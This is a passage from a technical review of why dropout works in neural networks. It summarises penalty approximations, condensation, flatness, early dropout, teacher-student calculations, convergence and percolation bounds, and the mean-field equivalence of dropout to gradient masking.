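The second derivative has two parts, one from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and the other from the curvature of the layers above. Wei and colleagues keep only the first part, which is never negative. For a softmax classifier, this part is the variance across classes of the rate at which each class's score changes with hⱼ, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. A unit therefore adds to the penalty if it is active and shifts the balance between classes to which the network assigns appreciable probability. When several layers have masks, their terms add up because the masks are independent.

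For logistic regression, this approximation is the formula that Wager and colleagues found, and it has the same weaknesses when the changes are large. The part it omits also matters. The approximation can't be negative and doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't reproduce the penalty of −10 in Helmbold and Long's small ReLU network.

The approximation was more accurate in a trained LSTM with q = 0.5 on its hidden layers. The exact penalty averaged 0.053 over the training text, and the approximation accounted for more than 80% of it. This may be partly because the next layer sums many units. If 100 units each contribute 1 and p = 1/2, the masked sum has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The noise is small relative to the sum only if most contributions have the same sign.

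Wei and colleagues build their substitute for the noise from the first-order term of the same expansion, the sum over units of (change in hⱼ) × (derivative of the loss with respect to hⱼ). This term averages to zero over masks, so it adds nothing to the penalty, but its gradient for any one random draw is not zero. They draw a random sign for each unit, scale it by √(q/p), and add the resulting gradient to the update.

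A network trained with the approximate penalty and the substitute noise, without dropping any units, matched ordinary dropout on Penn Treebank and beat it on WikiText-2, but each step took seven to eight times as long.

The weighting by predicted probability was essential. When Wei and colleagues gave every word in the vocabulary equal weight in the penalty, the best perplexity they got on Penn Treebank was 108.8, hardly better than with weight decay.

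The match is inexact, because the approximate penalty alone gave lower perplexity than training with 32 masks, by 4.6 on Penn Treebank and 5.8 on WikiText-2. Training with 32 masks comes close to minimising the true criterion, so a faithful approximation of the penalty should give about the same perplexity. The difference may be partly because Wei and colleagues multiplied the penalty by q/p, twice the factor in the expansion. The experiment shows that these formulas can replace dropout in an LSTM, but not that dropout works in exactly this way.

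The implicit effect also faded with more data. Wei and colleagues trained a Transformer, the type of network behind current large language models, with q = 0.1 on WikiText-103, which has 103 million words and symbols. The perplexity was 29.5 without regularisation, 23.4 with ordinary dropout, 23.1 with two or four masks per example, and 24.1 with the approximate penalty alone. On a fifth of the data, using two masks instead of one made no difference to the perplexity, but using four raised it from 46.1 to 47.4. In another architecture trained on the full data, averaging over more masks improved the perplexity, from 34.2 with one mask to 32.7 with four.

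Later work also trains Transformers with a penalty in place of dropout's random masks. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) reports that such penalties match or outperform standard dropout at classifying images and sounds and detecting actions in video.

Noise can also make networks perform worse. Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, also separated the explicit and implicit effects, for training that adds Gaussian noise to the units or multiplies them by it. They found that the resulting gradient noise is asymmetric and has very large values more often than a Gaussian would. Fully connected and convolutional networks trained with the noise did worse than networks trained with only its average effect. Whether the implicit effect helps therefore depends on the kind of noise and the network. Network size may also matter, since *Dropout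 and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets* (2026) concerns a limit in which the explicit effect changes.

### A bound that supports the penalty

Wei and colleagues also prove a generalisation bound for linear softmax classifiers. Cap the loss at B, let the inputs have length at most 1, and let A be a limit on the total length of the classes' weight vectors. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the loss on new data exceeds 1.01 times the training loss by at most

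(Aμ)^(2/3) × (B/N)^(1/3) + A√(Bν/N) + BA²/N.

Here μ is the average size of the loss's first derivatives with respect to the class scores, and ν is the average sum of its second derivatives. For two classes, ν is 0.5 if every prediction is 50:50 and about 0.02 if every prediction is 99:1.

The bound supports penalties that depend on the derivatives of the loss, such as the approximate dropout penalty. Earlier bounds for this setting grow only with the size of the weights, which would favour weight decay, but weight decay helped these language models little.

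The theorem contains no hidden layers, masks or drop probability, and it does not show that dropout makes μ or ν small. A classifier that had confidently memorised its training examples would also have small derivatives, so the limit A still has to exclude such classifiers. The bound also does not explain why the noise should help. Wei and colleagues mention a heuristic argument that noise pushes training towards weights where the noise is small, and call the effect of noise on regularisation a major open question.

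### A modified loss for finite steps

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, tried to express the noise as a penalty. They study squared loss, one output and masks on the last hidden layer, where the dropout penalty is exact. Their modified loss is

training loss + dropout penalty + (ε/4) × average over masks of the squared length of the gradient,

where ε is the learning rate and the gradient is that of the loss under a mask. Zhang and Xu call both additions implicit regularisation, so their "implicit" includes what Wei and colleagues call explicit.

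The last term corrects for the size of the steps. For the loss w²/2 and ε = 0.1, a gradient step multiplies w by 0.9, while following the gradient continuously for time ε multiplies it by 0.905. Adding (ε/4)w² to the loss changes the continuous factor to 0.900, which matches the step to three decimal places.

Under dropout, the average squared length of the gradient equals the squared length of the average gradient plus the gradient variance over masks. The last term therefore favours weights at which the choice of mask changes the updates little. This part of the argument is loose, because with a fresh mask at every step, the average step is exactly a gradient step on the dropout criterion, so the variance does not affect it. Zhang and Xu average the modified loss over masks, not the steps. Noise could still shift the average path over many steps, but their derivation does not track how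 the weights spread out.

In their experiments, the dropout penalty accounted for most of the gain in test accuracy. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST digits. Test accuracy was 79% without regularisation and over 88% with dropout. Adding the penalty to the loss, without masks, gave almost the same accuracy as dropout. The squared-gradient term alone improved accuracy only slightly.

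This is consistent with the LSTM results. Zhang and Xu used one masked layer and learning rates of at most 0.05 in this comparison. In their formula, the last term shrinks as the learning rate falls, while the penalty stays the same.

### Hidden units that align

Zhang and Xu found that dropout makes the input weights of hidden units line up along a few directions, which they call **condensation**. ReLU units whose input weights and bias together point in the same direction respond to the same feature, so a single unit could replace them. A condensed network therefore computes the same function as a narrower one.

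The dropout penalty explains why units' input weights tend to become parallel. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squares of each unit's contribution to the output on each training example. For example, two units might together have to produce outputs of 1 and 2 on two examples. If the first unit contributes 1 and 0 and the second contributes 0 and 2, the sum of squares is 5. If each unit contributes 0.5 and 1, the sum is 2.5. For a given network output, the penalty is lowest when all units contribute equally on each example, which for ReLU units active on all the data generally means that their input weights are parallel.

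For networks with one input and one ReLU hidden layer, plus a linear term, they prove a more precise result. If the network fits the training data exactly but could do so with fewer switches between curving upwards and curving downwards, an arbitrarily small change in the weights lowers the penalty and keeps the fit exact. The same holds for an exact fit in which two units facing the same way bend at different places between two neighbouring inner data points. The result identifies exact fits that dropout would move away from, but not where training ends.

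Zhang and Xu tested whether training follows this tendency in networks with 1,000 units per hidden layer. They chose starting weights that barely change in training without dropout, and the output of a network trained that way oscillated between the data points. With a keep probability of 0.9, the weights gathered in a few directions, an effect called condensation, and the output was smoother. Stochastic gradient descent with batches of two examples did not cause condensation, so not all training noise has this effect. Zhang and Xu also trained a network without dropout and then added the penalty to its loss, and the weights condensed without any dropout masks.

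In a further test, a network with 1,000 units had to learn a function from data generated by two tanh units with six parameters in total. With dropout, the network generalised well when trained on more than six examples, but without dropout it did badly.

*An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) explains condensation intuitively by saying that the surviving units must be able to replace the dropped ones. This is similar to the idea that dropout prevents co-adaptation, except that the units become copies of one another instead of independent detectors.

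Condensation makes a network simpler only if it reduces the number of distinct directions. Copying every unit of a network fitted to random labels, as in the earlier construction, lowers the penalty and makes many units parallel, but the network still computes the same function. Zhang and Xu do report fewer directions, relative to the width, in an 18-layer image classifier trained with dropout than in one trained without it. Both networks had the same width, so the number of directions was also smaller.

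### Flat minima

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it. Zhang and Xu moved trained weights in random directions and found that the training loss rose more slowly after training with dropout. Accuracy was also higher with dropout, in some cases by a lot:

| Network and data | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.1% | 98.7% |
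| 9-layer network, 2,048 images from CIFAR-10 | 59.2% | 60.6% |
| 20-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 34.1% | 54.7% |
| Transformer, 2,048 translation examples | 34.7% | 49.3% |

They also prove that, in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the penalty starts to lower the total curvature of the training loss once the network fits the data exactly, unless the penalty's gradient is zero. But in the table, changing dropout changed both flatness and accuracy, so the comparison does not show that flatness caused the gain.

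Total curvature is a poor measure in any case, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes it but not the network's outputs. For example, a unit with input 1, incoming weight u, outgoing weight v and loss ½(1 − uv)² has total curvature u² + v² at any minimum where both weights are positive. This is 2 when u = v = 1 and about 100 when u = 10 and v = 0.1. The approximate penalty that Wei and colleagues use also measures a kind of flatness, but it is based on how the loss responds to proportional changes in the hidden units, so this rescaling does not change it.

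Measures of flatness that are unaffected by such rescaling have not settled whether flatter minima generalise better either. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) finds that these measures are poor indicators of generalisation in modern settings, although they work in some restricted comparisons. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) finds that in two-layer ReLU networks, flatness provably implies generalisation in some cases, but in others some of the flattest networks generalise badly. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) finds that regularised networks often reach sharper minima and can still generalise better.

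The best argument for flatness uses more specific measures of it. Shoham and Mor-Yosef propose one in *Flatness After All?* (2025), based on a soft version of the rank of the matrix of second derivatives, which roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves. They show that this measure captures the expected generalisation gap if the network's predicted probabilities are accurate and its errors and confidence are unrelated to the derivatives of its output. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), most bounds based on flatness are either PAC-Bayesian or concern the minima at which gradient descent with large steps can remain stable. These results do not make the flatness that Zhang and Xu observed a sufficient explanation of dropout's benefit.

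### Dropout early in training

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, found that dropout made updates more consistent at the start of training, even though masks add gradient variance, which should have the opposite effect. They trained ViT-T, a small Transformer for images, on the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, with dropout (q = 0.1) and without it. The gradients were smaller with dropout, but the weights moved further from their starting point, which suggested that successive steps pointed in more similar directions.

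To test this, they computed gradients on many batches at the same weights and compared the directions in pairs, using ½(1 − cosine of the angle between two gradients). This is 0 for gradients in the same direction and ½ for perpendicular ones. For about the first 1,000 steps, the average over pairs was lower with dropout than without it. The batch gradients were also closer in direction to the gradient of the full network on the whole training set, but after about 1,000 steps they were further from it than without dropout. Averaged over the first 1,500 steps, dropout reduced this error in direction by 13.6% with the AdamW optimiser and by 9.3% with plain stochastic gradient descent.

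Liu and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Dropout gradients do not average to the full network's gradient, but early in training they varied so much less from batch to batch that they were closer to it overall. Liu and colleagues measured the total variation in gradient direction across batches, including the variation from the masks, whereas Wei and colleagues isolated the masks' contribution.

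The finding led them to **early dropout**, which uses dropout at the start of training and then switches it off. By default, the drop probability falls linearly to zero over the first 50 epochs (passes through the data), out of 300 or 600. The table compares it with no dropout and with q = 0.1 throughout. Mixer-S and Swin-F are two other small image networks, and each accuracy is an average over three runs:

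| Network | Accuracy, no dropout | Accuracy, dropout throughout | Accuracy, early dropout | Final training loss, no dropout | Final training loss, early dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T, 300 epochs | 73.9% | 67.9% | 74.3% | 3.443 | 3.394 |
| Mixer-S, 300 epochs | 71.0% | 67.1% | 71.3% | 3.635 | 3.591 |
| Swin-F, 300 epochs | 74.3% | 71.6% | 74.7% | 3.411 | 3.378 |
| ViT-T, 600 epochs | 76.3% | 71.5% | 76.7% | 3.033 | 2.991 |

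The accuracy gains are small, but they exceed the typical standard deviation between runs, about 0.14 percentage points. These networks underfit (they are too small to fit the data well), so dropout throughout training raised the training loss and lowered accuracy. Early dropout lowered the training loss.

Early dropout improved the fit to the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the view that dropout is only a regulariser, which makes the training data harder to fit but narrows the generalisation gap. Once dropout is turned off, training minimises the ordinary loss again, so the dropout penalty no longer applies and cannot explain the difference. In a convex problem with a single minimum, training for long enough would reach the same weights with or without early dropout. Any lasting benefit must come from where the early steps led in a non-convex problem, or from stopping training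 before it converges.

The lower gradient error is only a partial explanation. At the default batch size of 4,096, 1,000 steps are about three and a half epochs, much less than the 50 epochs of early dropout. The training loss with dropout was also higher than the baseline early on, even when measured with the masks off, and fell below it only later. Liu and colleagues suggest that early dropout may lead to a better local minimum rather than speed up training, but say that their analysis does not fully explain this. The minimum was hardly flatter, with a roughness score of 0.250 for early dropout and 0.258 for the baseline.

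Other tests support the role of gradient error. Early dropout no longer gave a meaningful gain with batches of 8,192 images, whose gradients are already closer to the gradient of the whole training set. It also gave no gain for ViT-B, a larger network that overfits, which reached 78.7% with or without it. For networks that overfit, Liu and colleagues tried the reverse schedule with stochastic depth, a relative of dropout that skips whole blocks of layers. Starting it only after 50 epochs raised ViT-B's accuracy from 81.6% to 82.3%, but they found no similar gain for two other large networks.

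The benefit of early dropout did not carry over to language models trained in a single pass through the data. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using drop probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They applied dropout either throughout training or during only the first 35%. Both schedules gave a higher loss on held-out text and lower scores on tests of grammar and question answering than no dropout, and the harm grew with the drop probability. These models hardly overfit, so regularisation could do little for them, but early dropout did not help either, although it is meant for networks that underfit.

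## Models in which the test error can be calculated

Bounds limit the test error only from above, so to show that dropout lowers it, researchers must calculate the error with and without dropout. Mori and Mignacco do this for a small network and artificial data. For very wide and very deep networks, other researchers have derived limits on the number of steps that dropout training needs.

### A teacher network and a student network

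Mori and Mignacco use a set-up from statistical physics in which one network, the teacher, labels random inputs and another, the student, learns from the labels. Because the researchers choose the teacher, they can calculate the student's error on new inputs. Hara, Saitoh and Shouno had studied dropout in a similar model in *Analysis of dropout learning regarded as ensemble learning* (2017).

Each input consists of d independent Gaussian numbers. The teacher has k hidden units and the student has m. A hidden unit applies a smooth S-shaped function, with values between −1 and 1, to its weighted sum of the inputs, and each network adds up the outputs of its hidden units. The label is the teacher's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². At each step the student receives one new example, a mask drops each of its hidden units with probability q, and a gradient step on the squared error changes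 the incoming weights of the remaining units. The outgoing weights stay at 1. The student multiplies its output by p at test time, as in the original version of dropout. The test error is half the mean squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's noiseless output.

With d = 50,000 inputs and two hidden units, the student has 100,000 weights, but its test error depends on them only through a few overlaps. An overlap is the scalar product of two units' weight vectors, divided by d. This is because, for Gaussian inputs, the weighted sums entering the hidden units are jointly Gaussian, and the overlaps are their covariances. With one teacher unit (k = 1) and two student units (m = 2), there are three overlaps between student units, counting each unit's overlap with itself, and two between student and teacher.

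A single step changes an overlap by an amount of order 1/d, which is partly predictable and partly random. Over d steps the predictable parts add up to a change of order 1, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave a change of order 1/√d. In the limit of large d the randomness disappears, and the overlaps follow a few ordinary differential equations that give their rates of change from their current values. Time in these equations is the number of steps divided by d. Mori and Mignacco solved the equations numerically and found excellent agreement with a single simulated training run with d = 50,000.

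### What the equations show about dropout

In one comparison the student had two hidden units, the teacher had one, the learning rate η was 1 and the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. Training with p = 0.68 gave a substantially lower test error than training without dropout.

Each student unit's weight vector can be split into a part along the teacher's weight vector and a remainder, which comes from label noise and from the particular inputs the unit has seen. The errors from these remainders add up in the output if the two units have the same remainder, but partly cancel if the remainders are independent. Without dropout, both units learn from every example and acquire similar remainders. With dropout, some steps train only one unit, and the remainders were much less correlated. Each unit also receives fewer updates with dropout, so it was less well aligned with the teacher,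 but the lower correlation reduced the test error by more than the poorer alignment raised it. These correlated errors are a third meaning of "co-adaptation", besides the backup units of Helmbold and Long and the uneven flows of Arora and colleagues.

The start of training allows an exact calculation. Suppose all student weights are zero. Each step then adds the same vector, a multiple of the label times the input, to the weights of every active unit. A unit is active with probability p, so the squared length of its remainder grows in proportion to p. Two units are both active with probability p², so the overlap between their remainders grows in proportion to p². Putting these rates into the formula for the test error gives

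rate of change of the test error = (2ηm/π²) × [ηs(p³ + (m − 1)p⁴) − kp²],

where s = k/3 + σ² is the mean square of the labels. The term −kp² comes from learning the teacher's weights, p³ from each unit's own remainder, and (m − 1)p⁴ from what the remainders have in common. Dropout lowers p⁴ fastest, which is why it can help.

For k = 1, m = 2 and η = 1, the best keep probability solves 4sp² + 3sp = 2. Mori and Mignacco plotted this solution against the label noise, and it agreed well with a numerical search using the full equations. The table reproduces the calculation and adds the rate at which the test error changes, starting from 1/6. Negative numbers mean that the error falls:

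| Label noise, σ² | Best p at η = 1 | Rate without dropout, η = 1 | Rate with best p, η = 1 | Rate without dropout, best η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | −0.135 | −0.141 | −0.152 |
| 0.09 | 0.77 | −0.062 | −0.102 | −0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | +0.270 | −0.038 | −0.061 |
| 1 | 0.34 | +0.675 | −0.018 | −0.038 |

At the two higher noise levels, training at η = 1 without dropout makes the student worse at first, while with dropout it improves. But the last column shows that a lower learning rate works better still. For σ² = 0.5, the best learning rate is 0.3. Mori and Mignacco find that when both the learning rate and p are tuned, the best p early in training is always 1, meaning no dropout. In this phase, dropout only compensates for a learning rate that is too high.

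The same reasoning largely explains why the best p falls as the student gets wider, a trend Mori and Mignacco connect with the idea that dropout prevents co-adaptation. The student's output is an unnormalised sum over its units, so the best learning rate without dropout, k/(2ms), is proportional to 1/m, and a fixed learning rate becomes too high as m grows. If η also shrinks as 1/m, the best p for a wide student hardly depends on m.

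### Later in training

After the early phase, the test error settles on a plateau, where every student unit is equally aligned with every teacher unit. Mori and Mignacco derive the height of this plateau exactly for a very small learning rate. If the student is much wider than the teacher, the best p is 11/12, about 0.92, whatever the widths. Their formula gives a plateau of about 0.0075k, which dropout lowers by only about 0.0012k/m².

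Label noise matters again once the learning rate is not negligible. For k = 1 and m = 2, the best p on the plateau is about

0.931 + η(0.023 − 6.445σ²),

which is 0.88 for η = 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.3. Unlike the early-phase result, the plateau result favours some dropout even at a very small learning rate.

To leave the plateau, the student's units have to specialise, each either matching a particular teacher unit or switching off. Strong dropout prevents this. For equally wide networks and a small learning rate, Mori and Mignacco find a critical keep probability p below which the plateau is stable, so the student stays there. This can be an advantage when the labels are very noisy. With a noise standard deviation of 1, a student trained with p = 0.7 never specialised but ended with a lower error than one that specialised with p = 0.96. With little noise, very weak dropout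 was best throughout training. At a standard deviation of 0.7, the lower p was better for short training and the higher p for long training, so the best p for a given network and data set also depends on training time.

Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, let p vary during training and searched for the schedule with the lowest final error. The best schedule uses no dropout at first, while the units quickly align with the teacher, and then increases dropout by gradually lowering p. With noisier labels, the best schedule starts dropout earlier and makes it stronger. By contrast, early dropout helped Liu and colleagues' underfitting image networks. The search kept the learning rate at 1, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a learning-rate schedule would give without dropout.

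### Steps to a given error in a very wide network

In *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training*, Mianjy and Arora (2020) bound the number of training steps a network needs to reach a given test error. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, with dropout masks on that layer, and is trained with logistic loss. Its outgoing weights are random signs that never change. Each step uses a fresh example and a fresh mask, then caps the length of each unit's weight vector. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove that the test error averaged over T steps is at most of order 1/T, so at least one network produced during training reaches a test error of ε within O(1/ε) steps.

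The proof relies on lazy training. In a wide enough layer of m units, each unit's weight vector moves only a distance of order 1/√m from its random starting point, and few units switch between active and inactive on a given input. The output is then nearly linear in the changes to the weights, so training resembles fitting a linear classifier to fixed random features. Lazy training is one of several limits of very wide networks, and dropout acts differently in others.

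The theorem also assumes that some classifier that is linear in these random features classifies almost every possible example correctly, by a margin of at least γ after the masks have weakened the features. This margin condition rules out label noise, which is what makes dropout useful in Mori and Mignacco's model.

The proof has three main steps.

1. Because the masks act on the last hidden layer, the full network's loss is at most the average loss of the thinned networks, as Hinton and colleagues noted.
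2. Choose target weights near the starting point that classify well by a wide margin. Whenever a thinned network has a substantial loss, the gradient step moves the weights closer to the target. The starting distance is limited, so the total loss over all steps is limited too, and the average loss falls as 1/T.
3. Each example is new when the network meets it, so the average loss on these examples estimates the loss on new data. There is no separate generalisation gap to bound.

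The theorem does not show that dropout improves on training without it. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, had already proved that plain stochastic gradient descent needs about 1/ε examples under the same kind of margin condition. The fast rate comes from the perfectly separable data, whereas in Wager and colleagues' Poisson topic model dropout itself improved the exponent.

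Mianjy and Arora point out that their guarantee is the same for every drop probability up to a maximum, because they define the margin γ at that maximum. For given data, masks multiply the margin by the keep probability p. The error bound grows roughly as 1/γ², so p = 1/2 makes it about four times as large as without dropout. They add that the analysis also works without building p into the margin, but the required width then grows as p falls. These are all upper bounds, so they do not show that dropout is slower.

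The theorem's constants make its guarantee impractical. For inputs of length 1, γ can be at most p/2, so 0.1 is a generous value. With γ = 0.1, 784 inputs and the highest learning rate the theorem allows, guaranteeing a test error of 10% takes about 125 million examples and 5 × 10¹⁵ hidden units.

Mianjy and Arora also prove that, with high probability, at least one of the thinned networks sampled during training has a test error of order 1/T, although it contains only about pm units. They tested this with convolutional networks on MNIST, using dropout on a top hidden layer of 100 to 250,000 units. The thinned networks were nearly as accurate as the full network, and the gap was larger for narrow layers and high drop probabilities. In wide layers, even random thinned networks with only a fifth of the units did well.

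The mask variance explains this pattern. If all units contribute equally to the output, a mask typically changes the output by a fraction √(q/(pm)). For p = 0.2, this is 20% with 100 units and 2% with 10,000. The experiment shows that wide networks trained with dropout tolerate masks, but it does not compare them with networks trained without dropout.

### Masks that cut every path

A mask that removes a whole hidden layer cuts every path from input to output, as the discussion of deep, narrow networks mentioned. For L hidden layers of m units, the chance that a path survives is

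θ = (1 − qᵐ)ᴸ.

*Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (December 2025) uses this formula to find how wide a deep network has to be. The title refers to percolation theory, which studies whether a fluid can cross a porous material. As L grows, θ tends to 1 if the width stays above ln L/ln(1/q) by a constant factor, and to 0 if it stays below by a constant factor. When the width equals this threshold, θ is about 37%.

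For 1,000 hidden layers and q = 1/2, the threshold width is about 10 units per layer. With 5 units per layer, a path almost never survives. With 10, one survives 38% of the time, and with 20, 99.9% of the time. At q = 0.9, the threshold rises to 66 units. It is lower for DropConnect, which removes individual weights, and is of the order of √(ln L).

The effect on training is clearest in networks without biases, the constants that units add to their input sums. If the non-linear function is zero at zero, such a network has zero output and zero gradient whenever the mask cuts every path from input to output, so only a fraction θ of the steps can change the weights. The paper proves that the expected distance of the weights from their starting point is at most a constant times θ times the sum of the learning rates.

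With 5 units per layer and q = 1/2, θ is 53% for 20 hidden layers and 4% for 100, so at a constant learning rate the deeper network needs at least about 13 times as many steps for the same limit on how far the weights can move. If the learning rate falls as 1/t after t steps, the sum of the learning rates grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of steps needed to move the weights a fixed distance grows at least doubly exponentially with depth, for a fixed width. This many steps are necessary for any learning but do not guarantee good results.

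With biases, a network whose mask cuts every path from input to output still outputs a constant and can adjust it, so the weights may change without the network learning anything about the inputs. The dropout criterion becomes the sum of the average loss over masks that leave a path, multiplied by θ, and the average loss over masks that do not, multiplied by 1 − θ. When θ is small, minimising the criterion is mostly a matter of finding a good constant output. The paper offers this as a heuristic argument, not a proof. It also cautions that the results do not establish that percolation explains why dropout slows training in practice, or that practical networks are deep and narrow enough for percolation to matter.

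Heavy dropout can stop a network from learning at drop probabilities well below those at which masks are likely to disconnect its input from its output. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, trained fully connected MNIST networks with two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 units. Above a drop probability of about 0.7, the test loss was high and hardly changed with more training data, though the exact boundary depended on width and depth. At a drop probability of 0.7, the chance that a mask disconnects any of these networks is below one in ten million, so percolation cannot be the cause.

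Masks can also weaken a signal without blocking it. Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, studies very wide, untrained networks with random weights and gives each input its own masks. As two inputs pass through the layers, the correlation between the network's responses approaches a fixed value that does not depend on the inputs. For ReLU units without biases and q = 0.1, that value is 0.63. Once the correlation is near it, each layer leaves about 64% of the remaining gap between them, so ten layers leave about 1%. At q = 0.7, each layer leaves only 16%, which may partly explain why Pan and colleagues' networks failed to learn. Without dropout, the gap shrinks much more slowly, as the inverse square of the depth. Fernandez Sarmiento proposes concentrating dropout near the input, which improved results most consistently in fully connected networks and less so in Transformers.

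### Which real networks the models resemble

The three main models make very different assumptions:

| | Teacher and student | Very wide network | Percolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fresh at every step, noisy labels | Fresh at every step, perfectly separable | Any, reused or fresh |
| Hidden layers | 1 | 1 | Many |
| Units per layer | Few, compared with the number of inputs | Extremely many | About ln L/ln(1/q) or fewer |
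| Result | The test error over time | An upper limit on the steps to a given error | A lower limit on the steps before the weights can move |

The teacher–student model most closely resembles training in a single pass over a long stream of noisy data, which is how language models are pretrained. Liu, Bauer and Manning found that dropout made this pretraining worse. The model is consistent with this, because in it dropout does not help early in training if the learning rate is well tuned, and helps little later if the labels are clean. The agreement is only qualitative, because the student has one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs.

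Mianjy and Arora's setting resembles a wide final layer trained on clean labels, such as those of handwritten digits, although real layers are far narrower than the theorem requires. The percolation analysis applies to fully connected networks that are deep and very narrow. Networks with hundreds of units per layer are far from the percolation threshold at ordinary drop probabilities. Many deep networks also have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, so a path survives even if a mask removes everything inside the block.

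None of the three models predicts the test error of a network that can memorise a fixed training set, as the networks in Hinton and colleagues' experiments could. Mori and Mignacco suggest using dynamical mean-field theory to extend their analysis to repeated examples, since it can track how the weights depend on examples the network has already seen. The extension would make it possible to calculate how dropout affects memorisation.

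## Very wide and deep networks, where the penalty disappears

In Mianjy and Arora's very wide network, the hidden units hardly move from their starting weights. Chizat and colleagues study networks in which the hidden units do move, and find that at ordinary learning rates the dropout penalty vanishes as the layer gets wider. Dropout then becomes equivalent to random gradient masking, which computes the gradient with the full network but updates only a random subset of units. Maass and Chizat extend the result to deep networks in *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets* (July 2026). If large networks behave like this limit, the penalty cannot be what makes dropout useful in them.

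### Three effects of one mask

Chizat and colleagues' network has one hidden layer, and its output is an average over units instead of a sum:

f = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ)/m,

where gⱼ is the output of unit j times its outgoing weight. They multiply the gradient by m, so that each unit keeps learning at a steady pace however wide the layer is. This choice is known as mean-field scaling.

A mask multiplies gⱼ by 1 + eⱼ, where eⱼ = rⱼ/p − 1 has mean 0 and variance q/p. It enters a training step twice. In the forward pass it changes the output, and so the error. In the backward pass it decides which units to update. Let gⱼ′ be the derivative of gⱼ with respect to one of the unit's weights. For one example with target y and squared loss, the change in that weight is proportional to

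(1 + eⱼ) gⱼ′ × [y − f − (e₁g₁ + … + eₘgₘ)/m].

Multiplying this out gives the ordinary step and three effects of dropout:

| Part of the step | Formula | Average over masks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | gⱼ′(y − f) | gⱼ′(y − f) |
| Random gradient masking | eⱼgⱼ′(y − f) | 0 |
| Propagation noise, from the other units' masks | −(1 + eⱼ)gⱼ′ × (sum over k ≠ j of eₖgₖ)/m | 0 |
| The unit's own mask, acting twice | −(1 + eⱼ)eⱼgⱼ′gⱼ/m | −(q/(pm))gⱼ′gⱼ |

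The average in the last row is the step that the dropout penalty adds. It arises because both passes use the same mask. With an independent mask for each pass, the average would be zero. Chizat and colleagues therefore define the penalty effect as the difference between using one mask twice and using two independent masks.

Suppose that p = 1/2 and that every gⱼ and the error y − f are about 1 in size. The three effects then change with width as follows:

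| Hidden units, m | Gradient masking multiplies a unit's step by | Standard deviation of the output over masks | Size of the penalty step, relative to the ordinary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 or 2 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0 or 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 0 or 2 | 0.016 | 0.00025 |

In a wide layer, the dropout penalty shrinks and only gradient masking keeps its strength. Chizat and colleagues measure the penalty's strength by β = 1/(mp), where mp is the average number of units that a mask keeps. With m = 4,000 and p = 1/2, a mask keeps 2,000 units on average and β is 0.0005. The dropout penalty is then qβ, or 0.00025, times the average of gⱼ².

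### Why the penalty needs a tiny learning rate

The penalty persists in an infinitely wide layer only if β does not shrink to zero, which requires the keep probability p to fall in proportion to 1/m. But a kept unit takes a step of τ/p, where τ is the learning rate. If p falls and τ does not, a vanishing share of the units takes ever larger steps and training breaks down, so τ must also fall at least as fast as 1/m.

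In a layer of 4,000 units, for example, β = 0.1 means that a mask keeps ten units on average, so p = 0.0025. If kept units can take steps of size 1 at most, the learning rate can be at most 0.0025, compared with 0.5 for p = 1/2. Training then needs 200 times as many steps to make the same progress.

What remains of dropout in the limit depends on how the learning rate and the keep probability change with width:

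| Learning rate as m grows | Keep probability as m grows | What remains of dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Gradient masking |
| Falls to zero | Falls in proportion to the learning rate, but more slowly than 1/m | Gradient masking, with each unit updating at random times |
| Falls to zero | Fixed, or falls more slowly than both the learning rate and 1/m | Nothing |
| Falls faster than 1/m | Falls as 1/m | The penalty |
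| Falls as 1/m | Falls as 1/m | All three effects |

Chizat and colleagues prove the first four rows and support the last with an informal argument. The first row is closest to practice. At every step, a fraction p of the units moves τ/p times as far as the full network's gradient would move them, and the others don't move. If dropout and gradient masking start from the same weights and use the same masks, then in the limit each unit follows the same path under both, over any fixed number of steps.

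The proofs assume squared loss, smooth and bounded functions gⱼ (which excludes ReLU units), and a fixed number of steps as the width grows, each using all the training examples. Chizat and colleagues suggest adding the penalty directly to the loss if it is wanted in a wide network. They prove that this matches dropout in the fourth row, and it does not require a tiny learning rate.

### The effects in a network of 4,000 units

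To measure the three effects separately, Chizat and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 4,000 hidden units to tell the MNIST digits 4 and 7 apart. Each run took 40,000 steps with batches of 64 images, roughly 250 passes through the data. The learning rate was 0.25, about 1,000 times 1/m, and the drop probability ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. They applied masks only in the forward pass, only in the backward pass, or in both, using either independent masks or the same mask (ordinary dropout).

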